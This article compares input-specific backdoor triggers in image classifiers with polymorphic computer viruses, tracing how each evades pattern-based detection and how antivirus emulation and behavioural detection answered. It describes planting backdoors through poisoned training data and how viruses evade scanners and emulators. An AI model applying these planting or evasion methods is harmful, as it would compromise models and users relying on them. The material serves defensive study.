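# Input-specific backdoor triggers and polymorphic computer viruses: evasion and detection compared

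## Basic terms of virus scanning and model backdoors

A polymorphic computer virus changes its visible code every time it copies itself, so antivirus software that searches files for a known sequence of bytes fails to find it. Input-specific backdoor triggers seem to pose a similar problem in machine learning. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone has deliberately put into a model, and a trigger is the change to an input that activates it. An input-specific trigger is different for every input, so a defender who searches for one common trigger is likely to miss it. Antivirus companies found workable answers to polymorphic viruses in the 1990s. Whether similar methods would help against backdoors depends on details of both fields, starting with how a scanner recognises a virus.

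### Viruses and their signatures

Cohen (1987) defined a computer virus as a program that infects other programs by altering them to include a "possibly evolved copy of itself". The definition allows copies to differ from their parent, but the first viruses to infect program files on DOS, the operating system of early PCs, attached identical copies of themselves to one program after another, according to *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* (Nachenberg, 1997). Almost all took over the host program's entry point, the first instruction that runs when a user opens the program. The virus therefore ran first, infected more files, and handed control back to the host, which then worked as usual. Some also carried a payload, code that damages the machine or displays a message.

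Identical copies of a virus are easy to find. A researcher who received a new virus looked for a signature, a sequence of bytes that occurred in every infection and, ideally, in no clean program. The scanner then searched each program file on the computer for every signature on its list.

Suppose that three infected files contain the following bytes, written in hexadecimal, where each pair of characters stands for one byte (the virus is imaginary):

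```
file 1:  3F 07 C1 5E 88 2A 10
file 2:  91 07 C1 5E 88 2A 44
file 3:  0B 07 C1 5E 88 2A E7
```

Only the middle five bytes stay the same, so 07 C1 5E 88 2A is a candidate signature. The scanner moves along a file one byte at a time and raises an alarm wherever it finds that sequence. A two-byte signature would be quicker to search for but much too common. In a file of 100,000 random bytes, a given pair appears by chance about one and a half times on average, while a given five-byte sequence has about a one in eleven million chance of appearing at all.

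Real programs are far from random, though, and many share library code, so even a long string can occur in thousands of clean files. Kephart's IBM patent, *Methods and apparatus for evaluating and extracting signatures of computer viruses*, describes how to automate the expert's judgement. The virus first infects decoy programs on an isolated machine, which yields several copies to compare. The procedure discards every byte that varies between copies, as well as stretches of data, because viruses and the people who modify them change data more readily than instructions. From the remaining code it takes candidate strings of roughly 12 to 36 bytes, estimates from a collection of ordinary programs how probable each string is in clean software, and keeps the least probable.

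A false positive is an alarm about a clean program, and a false negative is a failure to detect an infected one. A longer signature causes fewer false positives but matches fewer variants of the virus. Griffin, Schneider and colleagues, in *Automatic Generation of String Signatures for Malware Detection*, settled on 48 bytes after testing this trade-off at the antivirus company Symantec, which required a false positive rate below 0.1%. Choosing a good signature also requires knowing what clean software looks like. The same paper reports that Symantec acquired IBM's signature technology in the mid-1990s and found that it produced many false positives. Symantec's engineers believed the method had worked for IBM because IBM's customers were mainly companies, whose software is easier to sample, whereas home users run a much wider range of programs.

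The scanner matches only bytes, so it needs an invariant, some part of the virus that is the same in every copy. It does not test whether a file is harmful. EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* (2006) offers a file of 68 printable characters that contains no viral code and only displays a line of text when run. Most antivirus products flag it anyway, because their makers agreed on it as a safe way for customers to test an installation.

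### How a backdoor gets into a classifier

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, for instance photographs of traffic signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. Mathematically it is a function F with a large number of adjustable parameters Θ, most of them weights. For an input x it returns one probability per class, and the class with the highest probability is its answer. Training starts from examples xᵢ with known correct labels zᵢ and searches for the parameters that make the total error small:

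Θ* = argmin over Θ of Σᵢ L(F_Θ(xᵢ), zᵢ)

Here L is the loss, which measures how far the model's output for one example is from the correct label. The developer then checks the model's accuracy on a validation set, a set of labelled examples held back from training.

A model learns from examples, without written rules, how to tell a stop sign from a speed limit sign. Training picks up whatever in the examples predicts the label, including a pattern that an attacker has put there. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) demonstrated this in *BadNets* with a small fixed trigger. For images of handwritten digits, the trigger was one or a few bright pixels in the bottom right corner, and for traffic signs it was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note. They added copies of training images with the trigger and a false label, then trained the network on the mixture. The backdoor was in the values of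 the weights, and the network kept the architecture that its user had specified, so there was no extra component to find.

Gu and colleagues tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The backdoored networks' error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than an honestly trained network's, and they gave the attacker's chosen answer on at least 99.91% of triggered images. The attack worked less often on traffic signs, where a network with a yellow square as its trigger classified 90.3% of the marked stop signs as speed limits. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for the honestly trained network. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it note stuck on it, and the network labelled it a speed limit with 95% confidence.

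A validation set of clean images will not expose such a model, because those images never contain the trigger. When the trigger was a sticker with a picture of a bomb, the backdoored network's accuracy on clean speed-limit signs was 76.3%, compared with 88.3% for a network without the backdoor. That gap might have made someone suspicious if they had both networks, but a user who pays someone else to train a model normally has no such network for comparison.

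Gu and colleagues gave their attacker full control of training. This is the malicious trainer case, in which a user hands training to an outside service or downloads a finished model from a public collection. An attacker with less access may only be able to add poisoned examples to a data set that the victim then trains on in good faith. An attacker can also alter the weights directly, without going through the data. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) lists six points of entry, including collaborative training, in which many parties contribute to one model, and the shared software libraries that developers build on. Retraining does not necessarily remove a backdoor. In *BadNets*, a network for American traffic signs kept part of its backdoor after a simulated user had adapted it to Swedish ones. Its accuracy was 74.9% on clean Swedish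 signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger.

Data poisoning and adversarial examples are easy to confuse with backdoors. Ordinary data poisoning aims to make a model less accurate overall, which the developer will notice at the first accuracy check. An adversarial example is a small, carefully computed change to an input that fools a model nobody has tampered with. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues distinguished backdoors from adversarial examples in two ways. A backdoor has to be put into the model, and its trigger works on any input, while an adversarial change is made for one image and fails on others. Later triggers that vary by input blur the second distinction but not the first.

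Viruses were a widespread practical problem well before machine-learning researchers wrote about them. Nachenberg counted more than 10,000 DOS viruses by November 1996. Far fewer real attacks on models are documented. In its guide to attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, described real poisoning incidents involving a Microsoft chatbot, Google's spam filter and a malware-classification service. None of them, as described, involved a hidden trigger. The evidence on backdoors below therefore comes from experiments in which researchers act as both attacker and defender.

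### Measuring an attack and a defence

Researchers score a backdoor with two numbers, and an attacker wants both to be high. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output, and clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that it classifies correctly. For the yellow square, these were 90.3% and 89.3%.

A defender who repairs a model wants to lower the attack success rate without lowering clean accuracy. Either figure is nearly useless without the other, since a model so badly damaged that it never gives the attacker's answer has an attack success rate of zero. Yet when Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, they found that about 65% of those from AI conferences reported attack success rate and only about 48% reported clean accuracy. At security conferences, the figures were roughly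 80% and 39%.

False positives and false negatives are also the relevant measures for a defence that detects rather than repairs. Even a false positive rate that sounds low can produce many false alarms when attacks are rare. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of clean inputs, and one input in every 10,000 is triggered, it will raise about a hundred false alarms for each triggered input. Virus scanners have the same problem, because most files on most computers are clean.

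### Three questions a defender can ask

A virus scanner examines one object, the file. A backdoor attack needs both a compromised model and an input that triggers it, and it often begins with a poisoned training set. A defender can therefore look for signs of the attack in the training data, the model or the input, but a method built for one of these may not work on another.

| Question | What the defender holds | False positive | False negative |
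|---|---|---|---|
| Is this training example poisoned? | The training data, often with control of the training | A good example discarded | A poisoned example left in |
| Is this model backdoored? | The weights, usually with some clean labelled examples | A sound model rejected | A backdoored model put into use |
| Is this incoming input triggered? | The input and, at the least, the ability to query the model | An honest request refused | The attacker's input accepted |

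Only someone who has the training data can check whether an example is poisoned. Many methods look for outliers, assuming that poisoned examples differ measurably from the rest. According to NIST, these methods do better when the attacker controls a relatively large fraction of the data and worse against stealthy attacks. Someone who downloads only the finished model cannot use them. Abad and colleagues pointed out that the reverse also occurs when a company sends its own data to a closed commercial service for training, since the company can inspect the data but never sees the weights.

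Checking a model before use is the closest equivalent to scanning a file. Wang and colleagues assumed a defender who has the trained network, a set of correctly labelled samples and enough computing power to run tests. Other work assumes fewer resources. For example, *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) considers a defender with no data. This defender feeds values into the model's last layer and reads the output scores to determine whether there is a backdoor and which class it affects.

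Checking incoming inputs requires the least access. The defender may have only the model's answers to queries, which researchers call black-box access. *STEP* (2026), a study of backdoors in audio models, defines a white-box defender as one who has the training data and the model's internals, and a gray-box defender as one who has the internals but not the data. Abad and colleagues use "gray-box" for everything between black-box and white-box access.

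*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) favours checking the model over checking the data. Inspecting a model often takes expertise or heavy computation, but the defender does it once, whereas an input filter must examine every input for as long as the model is in service. This is a fair argument about workload but a weaker one about safety, because a backdoor missed by a single inspection stays in the model, while a filter that misses one triggered input may still catch the next.

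Like an early virus, the trigger in *BadNets* is the same every time, so a defender can search for it. Polymorphic viruses and input-specific triggers both remove this fixed pattern. Do they do so in the same way, or is the similarity only superficial? Antivirus companies learned to detect polymorphic viruses by running suspect programs in a simulated computer and, later, by judging programs on their behaviour. Can either method be adapted to defend models?

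## How polymorphic viruses evaded signature scanners

As long as every copy of a virus was identical, a scanner could match almost any part of it and did not have to read the whole file. Most viruses were smaller than 4 kilobytes and sat at the beginning or end of the host program, so according to Nachenberg, a scanner could find the vast majority by reading less than 8 kilobytes per program. Virus writers responded by making each copy look different.

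### Encrypted viruses

An encrypted virus stores its main part, the virus body, in scrambled form. It also carries a short decryption routine, which must stay unscrambled because the processor runs it first. The routine unscrambles the body in memory and then runs it. When the virus infects another file, it scrambles the body again, usually with a new key (the value that determines how the body is scrambled). The DOS virus Cascade was an early example.

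Nachenberg illustrated this with a notepad that lists the steps for sending a fax. A virus adds its own lines at the bottom and changes the first line so that the reader skips down to them. If the virus is encrypted, the added lines are gibberish, except for one that explains how to decode the rest. Two infected notepads might include the following:

```
notepad 1:  Shift each letter back by one.   WJSVT
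notepad 2:  Shift each letter back by two.   XKTWU
```

Both pieces of gibberish decode to VIRUS. A search for that word fails on both notepads, and a search for WJSVT finds only the first. But the decoding instruction is the same in both except for the number, so a scanner can search for the rest of the instruction.

Taking signatures from the decryption routine worked for most encrypted viruses, but these routines are short. Nachenberg put most of them at 10 to 15 distinct bytes or more, so the signatures were short and raised more false alarms. They also caused misidentification, in which the scanner correctly reports an infection but names the wrong virus. Konstantinou (2008) explained in *Metamorphic Virus* that viruses that do quite different things can share a decryption routine, and that some legitimate programs contain similar ones. Naming the wrong virus can ruin a repair, because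 antivirus software needs a few of the host program's original bytes to restore it, and the virus has usually stored them in its encrypted part.

Nachenberg and his colleagues therefore added a second check, called x-raying, for when the scanner found a doubtful signature. The analyst already knows what the decrypted body should look like. In the notepad example, the scanner would compare WJSVT with VIRUS and find that each letter had moved one place along the alphabet. The first letter gives a possible key of one, and the other four fit the same key. Four random letters would all fit it only about once in 457,000 attempts.

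X-raying could also handle slightly harder encryption schemes. In *The Evolution of Polymorphic Viruses*, Skulason gave an example in which the key increased by seven with every byte, a pattern he could see by comparing the encrypted and decrypted versions. More elaborate encryption defeated the method. Nachenberg reported that X-raying often succeeded because so many encrypted viruses used simple schemes, whereas Skulason thought only two products had ever used it and both had mostly given it up. They were probably looking at different viruses, since Skulason was writing about polymorphic ones.

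### From a few dozen decryption routines to billions

The decryption routine was now the weak point, so virus writers began to vary it too. An oligomorphic virus chooses from a limited set of routines. Whale, which appeared in 1990, carried a few dozen, and the later Windows virus Memorial could produce 96. A scanner can still detect such a virus with one signature per routine. Dr. Solomon Software recalled in *1990 The Game Gets More Complex* that some researchers spent weeks analysing Whale, although a couple of dozen search strings were enough to detect it. This approach becomes unwieldy as the set grows, and Konstantinou noted that most antivirus products tried to decrypt Memorial instead.

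A polymorphic virus uses a component called a mutation engine to build a new decryption routine for every copy. The routines differ in their instructions but must all do the same job, so the engine doesn't make random changes, which would usually crash the program. In a cipher using the 26-letter alphabet, for example, "replace each letter with the one before it" and "move each letter forward by 25" give the same result. The engine can also insert instructions that have no effect.

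| Type of virus | Decryption routine | Body as stored in the file | What a scanner can match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | None | Always the same | Bytes from the body |
| Encrypted | Always the same | Varies with the key | Bytes from the routine |
| Oligomorphic | One of a limited set | Varies with the key | One signature for each routine |
| Polymorphic | New for each copy | Varies with the key | No byte sequence long enough to be useful |

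The first known polymorphic virus was 1260, which Mark Washburn derived from an older virus called Vienna. Its name is the number of bytes it added to an infected file. Fridrik Skulason analyzed it for the British newsletter Virus Bulletin (1990) and found that the longest byte sequence common to all infected programs was three bytes, far too short for a signature. Dr. Solomon Software put the figure at two, and at one for a later virus of Washburn's.

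The virus still had recognisable features. Every infected file began with a jump to a point 1,260 bytes before the end of the file, and the same few working instructions always appeared, in varying order, within the first 39 bytes of the virus. A plain byte signature cannot match instructions that may appear in any order with anything between them, but a small program can check for them.

*Understanding and Managing Polymorphic Viruses* (Nachenberg, 1996) reports that Tequila and Maltese Amoeba caused the first widespread polymorphic infections in 1991. A Bulgarian virus writer known as Dark Avenger then released the Mutation Engine (MtE), which accounts date to either 1991 or January 1992. MtE was a ready-made component that other people could attach to their viruses, and it could produce billions of different decryption routines. By September 1992, at least four viruses were using it.

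In 1996, Nachenberg put polymorphic viruses at about 5% of the more than 8,000 known viruses. Symantec had found only 20 polymorphic viruses in the wild, meaning on the computers of ordinary users, but two of them, One Half and Natas, were among the 20 most common viruses in a survey that year. Researchers had by then identified 50 mutation engines.

### Detectors written by hand

Without a usable signature, antivirus researchers wrote a separate detection program for each polymorphic virus or engine. Skulason described one method for detecting MtE. The detector treats the file as infected and follows the file's opening instructions one at a time. If it finds an instruction that MtE could not have produced, it clears the file. If it reaches the end of the decryption routine without finding one, it reports an infection.

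Someone had to study the engine closely before writing such a program, and Nachenberg estimated that this often took days or months. Not every company had the staff for this work. Many had been taking their search strings from Virus Bulletin, IBM's scanner or a competitor's product, according to Dr. Solomon Software, and two years after Washburn's viruses appeared, many products still could not detect them. A detector for one polymorphic virus did not help detect the next, and each added detector slowed the scanner.

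False alarms also became more common, because the more forms a decryption routine can take, the more likely a harmless program is to resemble one of them. A company might respond to a false alarm with its whole emergency procedure, as it would to a real infection.

Shared engines gave defenders one advantage, because a scanner could look for the engine rather than the individual virus. Joe Wells, a researcher at the antivirus company Certus, found he could detect MtE viruses this way, as The Christian Science Monitor's *New Computer Viruses* (1992) reported. When a new MtE virus called Cryptlab appeared, Virus Bulletin (1992) expected programs that already recognised MtE to detect it easily. A scanner that recognised only the engine could not identify the virus or the damage it might do. Some researchers thought a general warning was enough, while others wanted to decrypt every infection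 far enough to name the virus.

### How well the scanners performed

*1992 Michelangelo*, a later chapter of Dr. Solomon Software's history, reports that the better companies quickly shipped MtE detectors that found 90 to 99% of cases and followed them with ones that found every case.

Yetiser (1992), in *MtE (Mutation Engine) Review*, tested three scanners on 1,000 copies each of two MtE viruses, Dedicated and Pogue. All three recognised every copy of Dedicated. On Pogue, the popular scanners SCAN and F-PROT scored 93.5% and 93.6%, and CatchMtE, which Yetiser's team had written, scored 100%. Most of the errors were misidentifications; F-PROT gave 61 copies the wrong name and missed only three. Some of the misnamed copies were unencrypted, because MtE left the body readable about 5.5% of the time. F-PROT also had a faster "quick scan" mode, which missed every copy.

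Even when a scanner caught enough infected files to warn the user, the files it missed could go on infecting others. *Hunting for Metamorphic* describes tests by the researcher Vesselin Bontchev in which scanners sometimes missed as many as 10% of MtE infections, and warns that this share could grow to 100% on a computer whose user kept replacing the detected files from backups. Suppose a scanner misses a random tenth of new infections, and the surviving copies reinfect all the restored files after each clean-up. After seven rounds, more than half of the files would contain an infection that the scanner could not detect.

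Skulason, who wrote F-PROT and was also Virus Bulletin's technical editor, tested his scanner overnight on slightly more than a million MtE samples, and it missed none. If the samples were random, that result would still be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about three in a million. Virus Bulletin acknowledged that the test proved only that a miss was very unlikely. Bontchev made the same point in a remark quoted by Stolz (1992), in *Re: SCAN 95b doesn't find MtE in EXE files*, saying that tests can show a scanner is unreliable but can never prove it reliable. Stolz replied that a proof might still be possible by analysing the engine itself to work out every decryption routine it could produce, then showing that the scanner detected them all.

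By 1995, some scanners detected polymorphic viruses far better than others. Virus Bulletin's *The 1995 Scanner Top Ten* (1995) compared 24 scanners. On a standard set of 230 infected files, they detected between 91.3% and 100%. On 4,796 files infected with polymorphic viruses, the range was 9.7% to 100%. One product failed to complete the polymorphic test, and 11 of the other 23 found fewer than half of the files. Some of the weak products were many months out of date, so the gap was wider than it would have been between current versions.

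The percentages also depend heavily on a few viruses, because four of them supplied 4,096 of the polymorphic samples. Two scanners detected exactly 500 files, the combined number of Groove and Coffee Shop samples, so they probably recognised only those two viruses in the set. This fits Skulason's complaint that work on one polymorphic virus did not help with another.

A high review score could also be misleading. Skulason described a company that had obtained the samples a reviewer was going to use and apparently added search strings for just those files. Its product scored 100% on the virus in the review, but later examination showed that it could detect only about 5% of the virus's possible copies.

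### The constant body

A polymorphic virus changed its encryption and its decryption routine but not its body, which Nachenberg described as passing word for word from one infection to the next. The mutation engine also stayed the same, since it travelled inside the encrypted part. A few viruses varied without encryption by rearranging blocks of their own code, but Skulason found that ordinary search strings could detect them. Metamorphic viruses, which rewrite the body itself, became important only later.

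Encryption hid the virus body only while it was stored in the file. A processor cannot run encrypted instructions, so the virus had to decrypt itself before it could infect anything. Every decryption routine, however complicated, left the same body in memory. Virus Bulletin observed in a 1993 tutorial that once the body was decrypted, detection was trivial and the risk of a false positive very low. A scanner that could run each routine safely in an emulator could therefore search the result for an ordinary signature, without having to recognise billions of decryption routines.

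## How antivirus responded with emulation and behavioural detection

Around 1993, several antivirus companies were secretly building emulators, according to Frans Veldman's *EMULATORS for Generic Decryptors*. An emulator is a program that imitates a computer, so a scanner can run a suspect file inside it without endangering the real one. Veldman, who wrote the scanner Thunderbyte Anti-Virus, was building one too.

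Antivirus companies used emulators in two ways. Generic decryption lets a virus decrypt itself in the emulator, then searches memory for a signature. Heuristic detection monitors what the program does in the emulator and needs no signature. Behaviour blocking monitors programs on the real machine instead. Heuristic detection and behaviour blocking are both forms of behavioural detection, which identifies a virus by what it does rather than by its bytes. Popular accounts often include generic decryption in this category, although it still identifies a virus by its bytes.

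### Decrypting the virus, then matching a signature

Nachenberg divided a generic decryption scanner into a processor emulator, a signature scanner and a control module. The emulator starts at the suspect program's entry point and executes its instructions in simulated memory. In an infected file, the first instructions usually lead straight to the decryption routine. The control module records which parts of memory have changed and has the signature scanner search them at regular intervals. Veldman's emulator also imitated the operating system, so a program that requested the DOS version number or waited for a key press got a plausible response.

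For the notepad virus described earlier, the emulator would follow the instruction to shift each letter back by one:

```
at the start:      WJSVT
after one letter:  VJSVT
after three:       VIRVT
after five:        VIRUS
```

The virus decrypts itself, so the emulator does not have to work out the key. *Hunting for Metamorphic* points out that a scanner can detect the virus from a partly decrypted body, provided the decrypted stretch is long enough in every copy.

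False alarms are rare and the scanner can name the exact virus, but someone must already have a sample of it. With a sample, the work was quick. Nachenberg wrote that an update now took minutes or hours, and Veldman recalled making signatures in one minute for viruses that had taken weeks to write. For some time, virus writers did not know about the emulators and kept disguising decryption routines that scanners no longer needed to recognise.

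The method also depends on the emulator behaving like the computer the virus was written for. When Virus Bulletin found that some scanners missed samples of a virus called Cryptor, their makers generated thousands of their own samples and detected them all. Many samples created on one model of Intel processor crashed on another, and in emulators of that other model, because the virus relied on a processor detail that Intel had left undefined. Emulating every file on every type of processor would have taken about 20 runs per file by Nachenberg's count, which was far too slow for customers. Veldman instead made his emulator detect when a result depended on the processor.

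### Deciding when to stop

Most files are clean, so the control module has to stop emulating a file at some point even if it has found no virus. Nachenberg estimated that five minutes of emulation per program would catch almost all polymorphic viruses, but a disk with 1,000 programs would then take about three and a half days to scan. Stopping after 15 instructions would be fast, but would miss viruses whose decryption routines begin with instructions that do nothing.

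A scanner may have to emulate millions of instructions to decrypt a virus. Veldman gave the example of SMEG, whose decryption routine could be 2,000 instructions long and decrypted one byte each time it ran. To decrypt a body of about 2,000 bytes, the scanner therefore had to emulate 4 million instructions and decide after each one whether to continue.

Early control modules looked for instruction sequences that Nachenberg's patent, *Polymorphic virus detection module*, calls "boosters" and "stoppers". Boosters often occur in decryption routines, and stoppers rarely do. If stoppers appeared before any boosters, the module classified the file as clean. If they appeared after several boosters, it treated decryption as finished and called the signature scanner. A rule added for one virus could break the detection of another, so developers had to retest the scanner on older viruses after each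 change.

The patent instead proposed profiling the instructions that each known mutation engine could produce. The scanner starts with a list of all known polymorphic viruses and removes one when the program executes an instruction that that virus's engine never generates. Once the list is empty, or the program has executed a set number of instructions, the scanner makes its final search for signatures. Skulason's MtE detector had used the same process of elimination for a single engine. Extending it to all known engines saved time, but this version of generic decryption required someone to study each engine first.

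Nachenberg compared the control module's task to the halting problem. Alan Turing had proved that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. The control module has a similar problem, because a program that has decrypted nothing in a million instructions might start on the next one. Nachenberg offered only a comparison, but Selçuk, Orhan and Batur, in *Undecidable Problems in Malware Analysis*, describe a proof by Royal and colleagues that no procedure can always tell whether a program will unpack hidden code and run it. It is possible to tell whether a program will do so within a fixed number of steps. Scanners in effect check only that, so they miss any virus that takes longer.

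### Judging a program's actions in an emulator

Generic decryption cannot find a virus that nobody has analysed, but heuristics, which are rules of thumb about what viruses tend to do, sometimes can. In a later patent, Nachenberg (1999) distinguishes static heuristics, which search a program's code for instructions typical of viruses, from dynamic heuristics, which run the program in an emulator and record its operations.

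Static heuristics can be fast, but a scanner may recognise only some of the many ways to write the same operation. Dynamic heuristics avoid much of this problem by checking the program when it calls the operating system. To open a file under DOS, a program had to place particular values in the processor's registers, its small internal stores. It could calculate those values in any number of ways, but they had to be there at the moment of the call, so the request was invariant even when the instructions leading up to it varied.

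The patent lists operations that count for and against a program. For example, going to the end of a file and then writing a jump instruction counts as highly suspicious, since many viruses attach themselves this way. Displaying a character on the screen counts as innocent. If the scanner detects an innocent operation and nothing highly suspicious, it can end the analysis.

Behavioural detection in an emulator works only if the virus shows its behaviour there. Some viruses infect files only under certain conditions, such as on a particular day of the month. Others install themselves in memory and wait until a different program calls the operating system, so the emulator may never reach the code that infects files. Nachenberg's solution was an exploration phase, in which the emulator runs at least once every substantial section of code in the area likely to contain a virus. This takes longer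 than following the program's normal path.

Some malware also behaves differently when it detects an emulator. Veldman described a virus that quit without decrypting itself if the simulated system gave an implausible response, and he changed his emulator to respond more realistically. But *Hunting for Metamorphic* concluded that some viruses would escape any emulated environment, however good, and that scanners would need specific detectors for them. By then, some scanners imitated DOS well enough for a virus to infect files on a simulated disk. Such an infection was strong evidence that the program was a virus, which kept false alarms down. Windows was much harder to imitate, and doing it thoroughly would have made scanning too slow.

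Veldman reported that a well-designed heuristic scanner could detect up to 80% of new viruses after decryption, though he gave no test results and had a product to sell. Without an emulator, a heuristic scanner could often determine only that a program was encrypted, as many legitimate programs are.

False alarms are more common than with signatures because harmless programs also open, change and copy files. ESET's *What are heuristics* acknowledges that each action a malicious program takes is also permitted in a legitimate one. A scanner therefore has to judge combinations of actions, and rules broad enough to catch unknown threats can easily flag harmless files. Broad rules that do not use emulation also cause false alarms. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Problems with Bloodhound.Exploit.45 pattern in Symantec AV* (2005) reported that in November 2005 a Symantec rule for malicious graphics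 files flagged almost any file in one common format, including those created by Excel, and stopped Excel from working properly. Symantec issued a correction dated the same day.

### Watching programs on the real machine

A behaviour blocker sits between running programs and the operating system and intervenes when it detects a dangerous action. *Behavior Blocking*, an article about 1990s products, describes one that could distinguish a database program writing to its database from a virus writing to another program.

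Monitoring a program as it runs on the real processor and operating system avoids several of the emulator's difficulties. Detection does not depend on how accurately an emulator imitates them. The monitor can catch a virus that waits for a particular date when that date arrives, and nobody has to decide how many instructions to run, because monitoring continues for as long as the program does.

Behavioural blocking is risky because the suspect program runs on the user's computer. The blocker has to recognise the threat before it does serious harm, or undo the changes afterwards. The testing organisation AV-Comparatives fails a product that neither prevents nor reverses every change within a set time.

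Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, had already identified the main source of false alarms. A virus makes the same requests to the operating system as other programs, so a detector needs some definition of legitimate use. Cohen suggested counting requests that are rare in normal use and raising an alarm above a threshold. An attacker who knew the threshold could stay below it, but lowering it would interrupt more legitimate programs. He thought the method might still be worthwhile if it slowed viruses without disrupting users too much.

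In its current guidance, *Configure Behavioral, Heuristic, and Real-Time Protection*, Microsoft rates the effect of these protections on users as high and warns administrators to expect alerts, blocked applications and slower machines. Nachenberg and Trilling of Symantec promoted behaviour blocking in 2002 against worms that spread too fast for signature updates, but they called it a "complementary technology" and saw "no silver bullet" for such threats.

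### Viruses with no constant body

Metamorphic viruses, which rewrite their own bodies for each copy, undermined the assumption behind generic decryption. *Hunting for Metamorphic*, by Péter Ször and Peter Ferrie of Symantec, explains that a scanner can take a snapshot of a polymorphic virus once the virus has decrypted itself, but that there is no equivalent moment with a complex metamorphic virus, because its body is different in every copy, even in memory.

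Some viruses that rearrange themselves are still easy to detect. Win32/Ghost could arrange its ten subroutines in 3,628,800 orders, but ordinary search strings still worked because the code inside each subroutine stayed the same. Zperm, by contrast, added and removed instructions throughout its body, and no search string could detect it in files or in memory.

Emulators were still useful, but now for checking a program's requests to the operating system. ACG, a metamorphic DOS virus, varied its instructions but made certain requests with the same register values each time, at least within one class of its variants. A scanner could run the program in an emulator, stop it at each request and check those values. Several matches together identified the virus. Most antivirus products still missed ACG sometimes because their emulators could not trace code this way.

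Other detectors looked at changes to the infected file. The encrypted form of the Zmist virus made one section of an infected program at least 32 kilobytes larger in memory than on disk. Legitimate compressed programs can show the same difference, so checking for it alone produced false alarms. Ször and Ferrie thought perfect detection would require a routine that could recover the virus's essential instructions from any copy. That meant studying each metamorphic virus closely, which generic decryption had made largely unnecessary for polymorphic ones.

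### Why no detector can be perfect

In a 1984 paper, Cohen proved that no program can correctly sort all programs into viruses and non-viruses. If a perfect detector D existed, an attacker could write a program that contains D and runs it on the program itself. If D classifies the program as a virus, the program does nothing harmful. If D classifies it as not a virus, it infects other files. D is wrong in both cases, so a perfect detector cannot exist.

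According to Selçuk and colleagues, Franz Steinparz pointed out a small gap in the argument. If D is itself a virus, a program that runs D may spread an infection, so "virus" could be the right answer. Cohen later gave a more formal proof by showing that a perfect virus detector could be used to solve the halting problem.

Detecting viruses by their behaviour has the same theoretical limit as detecting them by their appearance. Cohen's example was a compiler, a program that turns source code into a runnable program. A compiler can compile a new version of itself, so it counts as a virus under his definition, but it acts like one only on certain inputs. To predict its behaviour exactly, a detector would have to judge those inputs by their appearance, which Cohen had already shown to be impossible in general.

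Cohen added that every virus can be detected by some method, and that every method can be evaded by some virus. In 2000, David Chess and Steve White showed that the first claim is false for some viruses that change form. Their theoretical virus contains a subroutine that examines the virus and lets it spread only if the result is "clean". The subroutine can change from copy to copy, so for any proposed detector, some copy contains that detector as its subroutine. This copy spreads if the detector clears it and does not spread if the detector flags it, so the detector is wrong either way. Even someone who has fully analysed the virus cannot write an error-free detector for it. Researchers have since proved comparable results about undetectable backdoors in models.

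A virus of limited length is easier to detect in theory, but perhaps not in practice. Spinellis (2002) proved that reliably recognising every form of such a virus is NP-complete, and researchers generally believe that NP-complete problems have no efficient solution in the worst case. In his construction, each new copy of a virus tries another combination of true and false values in a logical formula and records whether any combination so far has made the formula true. If a scanner finds a program with this record set to "true", it must work out whether the formula can ever be true to decide whether the virus could have produced that program. A formula with 40 variables has about 1.1 trillion possible combinations.

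Detection is much easier when it does not have to be exact. Spinellis noted that a detector could flag every program with the virus's general structure, whatever its record contained. Such a detector would be fast and would catch every real copy, along with some programs that the virus could never have produced. Few users would mind, since hardly any legitimate program would have that structure.

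The same compromise works for other problems that have no exact solution. Selçuk and colleagues describe a tool by Christodorescu and colleagues that compared programs with hand-written templates of malicious behaviour, such as decrypting code or sending mass email. It detected all 14 variants of the Netsky and Bagle worms but, because of a limitation in the prototype, none of the seven variants of Sober. It raised no false alarms on the clean programs it could analyse, which were about 98% of the sample. Another tool, MineSweeper, searched for malicious behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. It found both the condition and the behaviour in every real sample its makers tried, taking 2 to 28 minutes for each, but it is not guaranteed to find them every time.

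### Did behaviour replace signatures?

Around 2001, Ször and Ferrie wrote that generic methods had never become more popular than scanners, which does not fit the common story that antivirus companies replaced signatures with behavioural detection when signatures stopped working. The generic methods they had in mind were behaviour blocking and integrity checking, which records what clean programs look like and reports later changes. Some old DOS viruses had beaten these methods, but Ször and Ferrie thought people were wrong to conclude that the methods were useless.

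Scanners did more than compare bytes, however. In *Heuristic Analysis*, Harley and Lee (2012) called it a persistent myth that antivirus software could detect only known viruses, since scanners had long included heuristics for unknown ones. Coverage of the subject may have made signatures seem obsolete. Securelist, a site run by the antivirus company Kaspersky, focused an overview of detection methods on heuristics and behaviour analysis because it found signatures too "primitive and repetitive" to say much about, but this doesn't mean that products had stopped using them.

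Recent tests give a better idea of how much each stage contributes. In March 2026, AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) evaluated 20 consumer products against 10,000 samples of recent, widespread malware. The testers first scanned the files offline and then with an internet connection, which let products consult their makers' online services. They then ran any sample the scans missed to see whether the product would stop it or reverse its changes. The final column counts false alarms on a separate set of clean files.

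| Product | Detected by offline scan | Detected by online scan | Blocked in total, including after running | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 20 | 91.2% | 96.8% | 99.79% | 14 |
| Kaspersky | 92.1% | 97.8% | 99.97% | 2 |
| Microsoft | 89.2% | 98.1% | 99.93% | 3 |
| Trend Micro | 85.6% | 93.4% | 99.09% | 8 |
| Panda | 56.1% | 88.2% | 99.17% | 54 |

On average, products recognised more than nine in ten samples before the malware ran, even offline. The online scan missed about 320 of the 10,000 samples, and only about 21 got past every form of protection. Panda's later stages made up for much of the weakness of its scan, although it also raised the most false alarms.

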